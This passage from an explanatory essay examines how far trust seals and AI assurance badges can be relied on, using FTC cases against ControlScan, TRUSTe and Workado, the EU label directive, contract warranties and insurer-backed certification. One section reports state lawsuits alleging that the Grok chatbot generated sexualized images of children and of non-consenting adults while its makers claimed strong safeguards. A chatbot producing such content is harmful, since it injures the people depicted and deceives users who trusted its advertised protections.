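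The hospital starts with the issuer. Know Center (2026) calls itself "an independent qualifying body" and writes that the seal stands for "verified quality and transparency" and "responsible use of AI". The hospital can't learn from these phrases what the assistant had to do to pass. It should request the assessment guideline and ask whether anyone accredits Know Center for this work and whether Know Center has helped the vendor build or improve the product.

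The buyer next checks the seal's scope. According to Know Center's *What is the “Trustworthy AI – by Know Center” Seal of Quality?*, the seal can apply to an AI tool, service, system or model. A seal for the speech-to-text model would not cover the assistant's summaries or its access to patient records.

Successful applicants get a certificate and a web address with a seal ID, so the hospital can look up the entry. The hospital should check that the address belongs to Know Center, because a vendor could build a convincing page of its own. Suppose the entry names version 3 of the vendor's speech model and gives an assessment date in October 2026. If the vendor moved to version 4 in November and the hospital would be buying the whole assistant, the entry doesn't cover the current model or the rest of the product.

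The hospital then asks the vendor for the assessor's findings, including any exceptions. Suppose these show that the assessor reviewed error rates the vendor had measured itself and did not test recordings with background noise. The claim on the website now means only, roughly, that in October Know Center relied partly on the vendor's own figures to find that an earlier version of one component met its guideline.

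That is still some evidence in the vendor's favor, but it doesn't answer the hospital's main questions. Before signing, the hospital could ask for results on version 4, test the complete assistant on 200 of its own consultations with patients' consent, and have the vendor put its promises about recordings in the contract.

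## What a false claim costs

A false badge can leave several parties paying: the seller that displayed it, the scheme owner that lent its name to it, and the assessor, who may have signed a conclusion without doing the work. An insurer pays only if it sold a policy that covers the loss. The seller is usually the easiest to pursue, as with MORSECORP and its security score. A buyer may struggle to sue the assessor because the assessor's contract is normally with the seller, though assessors who are accountants also risk their licenses and discipline from the AICPA. For scheme owners, the clearest evidence comes from two American cases about website seals.

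### ControlScan's substitute seals

ControlScan, an Atlanta company, began selling security and privacy seals to online shops in about October 2005. Shoppers could click on a seal to read what it meant. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law against deceptive business practices, sued the company. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) alleges that in many cases ControlScan did far less than it told shoppers it did.

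| Seal | What ControlScan told shoppers | What it did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Their personal information was safe with the site | Checked the company's address, ownership and domain registration |
| Verified Secure | It had verified the site's security as of today's date | Scanned the site once a week |
| Registered Member | The site was working toward the card industry's security standard | Gave the seal to sites that had failed a scan, and didn't check whether they fixed anything |
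| Privacy Protected | It had reviewed the site's privacy policy and practices | Gave the seal to sites that posted a policy, without reviewing their practices |
| Privacy Reviewed | It had reviewed the site's privacy policy | Gave the seal to sites that had not posted a policy |

Sites that didn't qualify for the better seals got Registered Member or Privacy Reviewed instead. A site got the Registered Member seal because a scan had found an actual or potential severe weakness, so a shopper who knew this would have trusted the site less for displaying the seal.

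ControlScan settled without admitting that it broke the law. The settlement barred it from misstating what it checked or how often, and required it to have sites remove the seals. It had 30 days to notify companies that had received seals since January 2007 (FTC, 2010). The settlement included a $750,000 judgment but suspended it because ControlScan could not pay, according to the FTC's announcement. The founder and former chief executive, Richard Stanton, had to give up $102,000. Pursuing founders personally is one way to deter people whose companies have little money to lose.

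### TRUSTe's skipped reviews

TRUSTe, whose seal Edelman found more often on bad sites than on good ones, told visitors that it recertified every sealed site each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but let customers keep calling it a nonprofit in their privacy policies, using wording that TRUSTe had once supplied.

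TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015). The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or corporate status, and from giving other companies the means to do so, such as inaccurate model wording. TRUSTe also had to keep detailed records of its children's privacy program for ten years. Each violation of the order could cost up to $16,000.

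TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, replied that the clients in question had multiyear agreements and that TRUSTe had recertified most of them every two years, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. If so, TRUSTe did more checking than the number of missed reviews suggests, but still only about half of what it had promised for those sites.

Consumer groups complained that $200,000 was "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC answered that the payment reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. Under the deterrence condition described earlier, a false claim is unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeds G/L, the gain divided by the loss. If TRUSTe's gain was those fees and its only loss was the payment, G was larger than L, and skipping the reviews would have been profitable even if detection had been certain.

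However, the fees may overstate the gain, because TRUSTe would also have collected them if it had done the reviews. In that case it gained only what the reviews would have cost. The payment works out at less than $200 per skipped review. If a review would have taken $100 of staff time, TRUSTe saved about $100,000, and the chance of detection had to exceed 50% for the expected payment to be larger than the saving. If a review would have cost $300, the saving would have been larger than the payment even if detection were certain.

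TRUSTe's losses also included legal fees, extra reporting and any customers who left. If these came to another $800,000, the threshold at $300 per review would fall to 30%. So the consumer groups were probably right about the payment, but bad publicity may have been a much stronger deterrent.

In April 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York State over its children's privacy program, which the FTC had approved. According to the law firm Hunton, the state's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan "most or all" of its 32 customers' websites for outside tracking software on children's pages. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* reports that the customers included Hasbro and Roblox and that TRUSTe paid $100,000. Some of the missing scans may date from before the FTC's order, so the case doesn't prove that the order failed to deter TRUSTe. It does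 suggest that the owner of a scheme may not do the checks even when the government has approved the scheme.

### The FTC and claims about AI

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than guessing. Workado's customers submitted marketing material, but the underlying model had been trained or tuned only to classify academic writing.

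The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a settlement that requires no payment. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must publish a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order became final in August 2025 and lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. A seller in Workado's position therefore risks little money on its first false claim and much more on the next. The duty to publish evidence may help buyers more than a fine would, and it would be a good rule for AI badges too.

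DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about AI products but has become more reluctant to restrict the products themselves. In December 2025 it canceled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the service was not illegal just because customers might use it to write fake reviews. Its recent cases mostly concern what a product does or how much money a buyer can make from it.

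| Seller | Alleged false claim | Amount in the order | Amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector was 98% accurate | None | None |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | Their AI service aimed ads using conversations picked up by smart devices, with consumers' consent | $930,000 | $930,000 |
| Air AI | Buyers were likely to earn substantial income and could get refunds | $18 million | $50,000 |
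| FBA Machine | Buyers would earn substantial income from online stores run with AI software | $15.7 million | Reduced because of inability to pay |

The FTC made the Cox Media Group orders final in August (FTC, 2026). According to the FTC, the companies' service did not listen to anyone, and they were reselling email lists. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's operators could not pay the full judgment against them, so they owe less than 0.3% of it.

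The agency has since turned to much richer companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on October 14, 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Less than two weeks later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The demands are for gathering evidence and don't mean that either company broke the law. But they show that an agency can compare a developer's advertising with its internal records, which a buyer normally can't do.

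### The suits over Grok

On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced separate suits against SpaceX, its social media company X, and the two former xAI companies behind the Grok chatbot. The states accuse the companies of telling users that Grok was safe while it produced sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). A nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images on X in 11 days, but it did not assess how many were made without consent.

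Much of the evidence is the companies' own assurance claims. Oregon quotes X's policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. It also quotes a Grok 4 model card (a developer's public description of a model) that described safeguards for refusing requests for child sexual abuse material. Finally, it cites Elon Musk's January statement that he was aware of "literally zero" nude images of minors made by Grok.

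To counter these statements, Oregon alleges that xAI's entire safety organization had two or three people before it launched its image generator in August 2025. The Washington Post article it cites describes a narrower AI safety team of that size and reports that other people also had safety duties. Oregon also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearinghouse in 2025, and that over 90% could not initially be acted on because they lacked user and location details.

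A spokesperson replied that the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards. The companies can still contest the allegations in court. Whether they misled anyone may depend on how a court reads phrases such as "zero tolerance", which could describe either a policy or a result.

Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each willful violation and Virginia up to $2,500. Both states also want the companies to give up money they made through the alleged violations, and Virginia wants restitution for consumers. The number of violations could matter more than the cap on each one. If an Oregon court counted ten false statements once each, the maximum would be $250,000. If it counted a violation for each of 10,000 users who saw them, the maximum would be $250 million, and only that larger amount would matter much to a company as large as SpaceX.

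In January, 35 attorneys general had written to xAI about the images. They demanded assurances that its new safeguards were effective, durable and consistently enforced, according to the Washington State Attorney General. A state could later challenge any such assurance.

### The EU's ban on self-made green labels

The American cases each deal with one misleading seller, but the EU has banned a whole class of environmental and social labels. Since September 27, 2026, under Directive 2024/825, a company may not show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. A company that prints its own green leaf on a package breaks this rule even if the product is as good for the environment as the leaf suggests.

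The directive also sets conditions for the scheme. It must:

- publish its requirements and admit any seller that meets them, on fair terms
- consult experts and other interested groups about the requirements
- have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label
- have compliance monitored by a third party that is independent of both the seller and the scheme owner

The proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring companies to have explicit environmental claims independently verified before using them. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, amid concern about the burden on very small companies, and the final negotiations stopped. So a detergent maker now needs a certification scheme for its green logo. No outside verifier has to approve a written claim that its bottle is 50% recycled plastic, although general consumer law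 still applies if the claim is false.

The EU and the United States seem to have no equivalent rule for AI safety labels. EU consumer law already bans displaying a trust mark without authorization, which covers a seller that copies someone else's badge, but it doesn't stop a company from starting an AI badge scheme that passes every applicant. A label about an AI system's fairness might count as a claim about social characteristics under the new directive, but a security badge probably would not.

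If the EU applied the same conditions to AI badges, several would have to change. A STAR self-assessment involves no third party, and Nemko both writes the criteria for its mark and does the checking. AIUC would probably have to hand its attack tests to an independent body. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would come closest to qualifying. But the conditions include little about how strict a check must be, so a scheme could meet them and still be easy to pass. The rule protects consumers, whereas many buyers of AI products are businesses.

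### Warranties and liability in the contract

A business buyer can create its own penalty for a false claim by putting the claim in the contract as a warranty, which is a promise that a stated fact is true or that a product will perform in a stated way. If the seller breaks that promise, the buyer can usually claim compensation.

Vendors often cap this liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a hospital that pays $60,000 a year for an AI assistant and loses $2 million to a leak can recover only 3% of its loss. A vendor that earns $300,000 from a false claim loses money on it only if more than five such customers recover the full cap. Contracts also commonly state that they are the entire agreement, so a badge on the vendor's trust page may not count as a promise.

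The hospital could ask the vendor to warrant that its SOC 2 Type 2 report has a clean opinion and covers the note-taking product. It could also ask for notice if the report lapses and a higher liability cap for false statements about security. A buyer should be a little suspicious of a vendor that advertises a certificate but won't mention it in a contract, although some lawyers routinely refuse extra warranties.

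### When an insurer has something to lose

A warranty is worth little if the vendor can't pay. An insurer usually can, and AIUC's founders argue that the risk of having to pay claims keeps its certification honest. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares AIUC with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when ratings were inflated partly because companies paid the agencies that rated them. But unlike an insurer, which has to pay claims, those agencies did not have to pay investors when a highly rated bond failed.

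How much this helps depends on the policy. Suppose a company charges vendors $50,000 for certification and $30,000 for a year's insurance. A good agent has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss during the year, and a bad one has a 10% chance. The table shows what the company can expect to make from certifying an agent it knows is bad, ignoring its own costs.

| Insurance | Average payout | Company's average result |
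|---|---|---|
| Covers the full $1 million | $100,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| Excludes half of the likely losses | $50,000 | Makes $30,000 |
| Pays no more than $250,000 | $25,000 | Makes $55,000 |
| Vendor buys certification only | $0 | Makes $50,000 |

This company has a financial reason to reject the bad agent only under full cover. If the certification fee rises to $80,000, it has no such reason even with full cover, because it makes $10,000 on average from accepting the agent. It could also accept the agent and charge a higher premium, which would protect the company without warning buyers.

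An insurer's stake makes a badge more credible when every certified vendor has to buy cover, the limit is close to the damage an agent could do, and the policy covers the failures that the badge is about. If a badge suggests that an agent resists prompt injection but the policy excludes prompt injection, the insurer loses nothing when that claim is wrong. The business that sells the policy may also have little at stake, because some insurance businesses design and sell policies but leave another insurer to pay most of the claims. Buyers can't see any of this from a badge, so they should ask for the limit, the exclusions and the name of the insurer that bears the loss.

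Insurers with a lot to lose can still misjudge a risk. Before 2008, specialized bond insurers guaranteed many of the mortgage securities that later failed, and one of the largest, Ambac, filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Insurers of AI agents have only a short record of claims to learn from.

Insurance may also not pay out when a vendor has lied. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, and an insurer can sometimes cancel a policy that a customer obtained with false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. The risk of losing cover gives vendors a good reason to answer insurers honestly, but a hospital harmed by a dishonest vendor could be left with no policy to pay its claim.

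### Whether liability makes sellers say less

The Grok suits could give developers a reason to publish shorter model cards. If a state could seek $25,000 for each false statement, a card with 200 factual statements could cost its developer up to $5 million, compared with $500,000 for a card with 20. A cautious lawyer might also replace a measured failure rate with a sentence about taking safety seriously, which is harder to prove false but gives buyers almost no information.

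Saying less still carries some risk, since both states also accuse Grok's makers of failing to disclose or concealing known problems. The FTC took a similar approach in a policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to DiResta's summary, an AI's wrong answers do not by themselves break the law, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely they are. On that view, a vendor that measures its error rate and writes "about 4% of notes contain an error" is safer than one that writes "highly accurate".

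Part of the objection still holds, because an honest list of weaknesses can help people who sue the developer. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every developer to answer the same questions, so that candid developers would not stand out. They could also limit penalties for developers that promptly report and correct a mistake. No one seems to have measured how many true safety claims companies have dropped for fear of lawsuits.

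Some claims can disappear without harming buyers. Buyers were better off without Workado's 98% figure, since the company lacked the evidence to support it. A seller with good but limited evidence can narrow its claim instead of dropping it. If Workado had measured 98% accuracy on 1,000 academic essays, it could have advertised exactly that, and a customer who wanted to check marketing copy would have known to look elsewhere.
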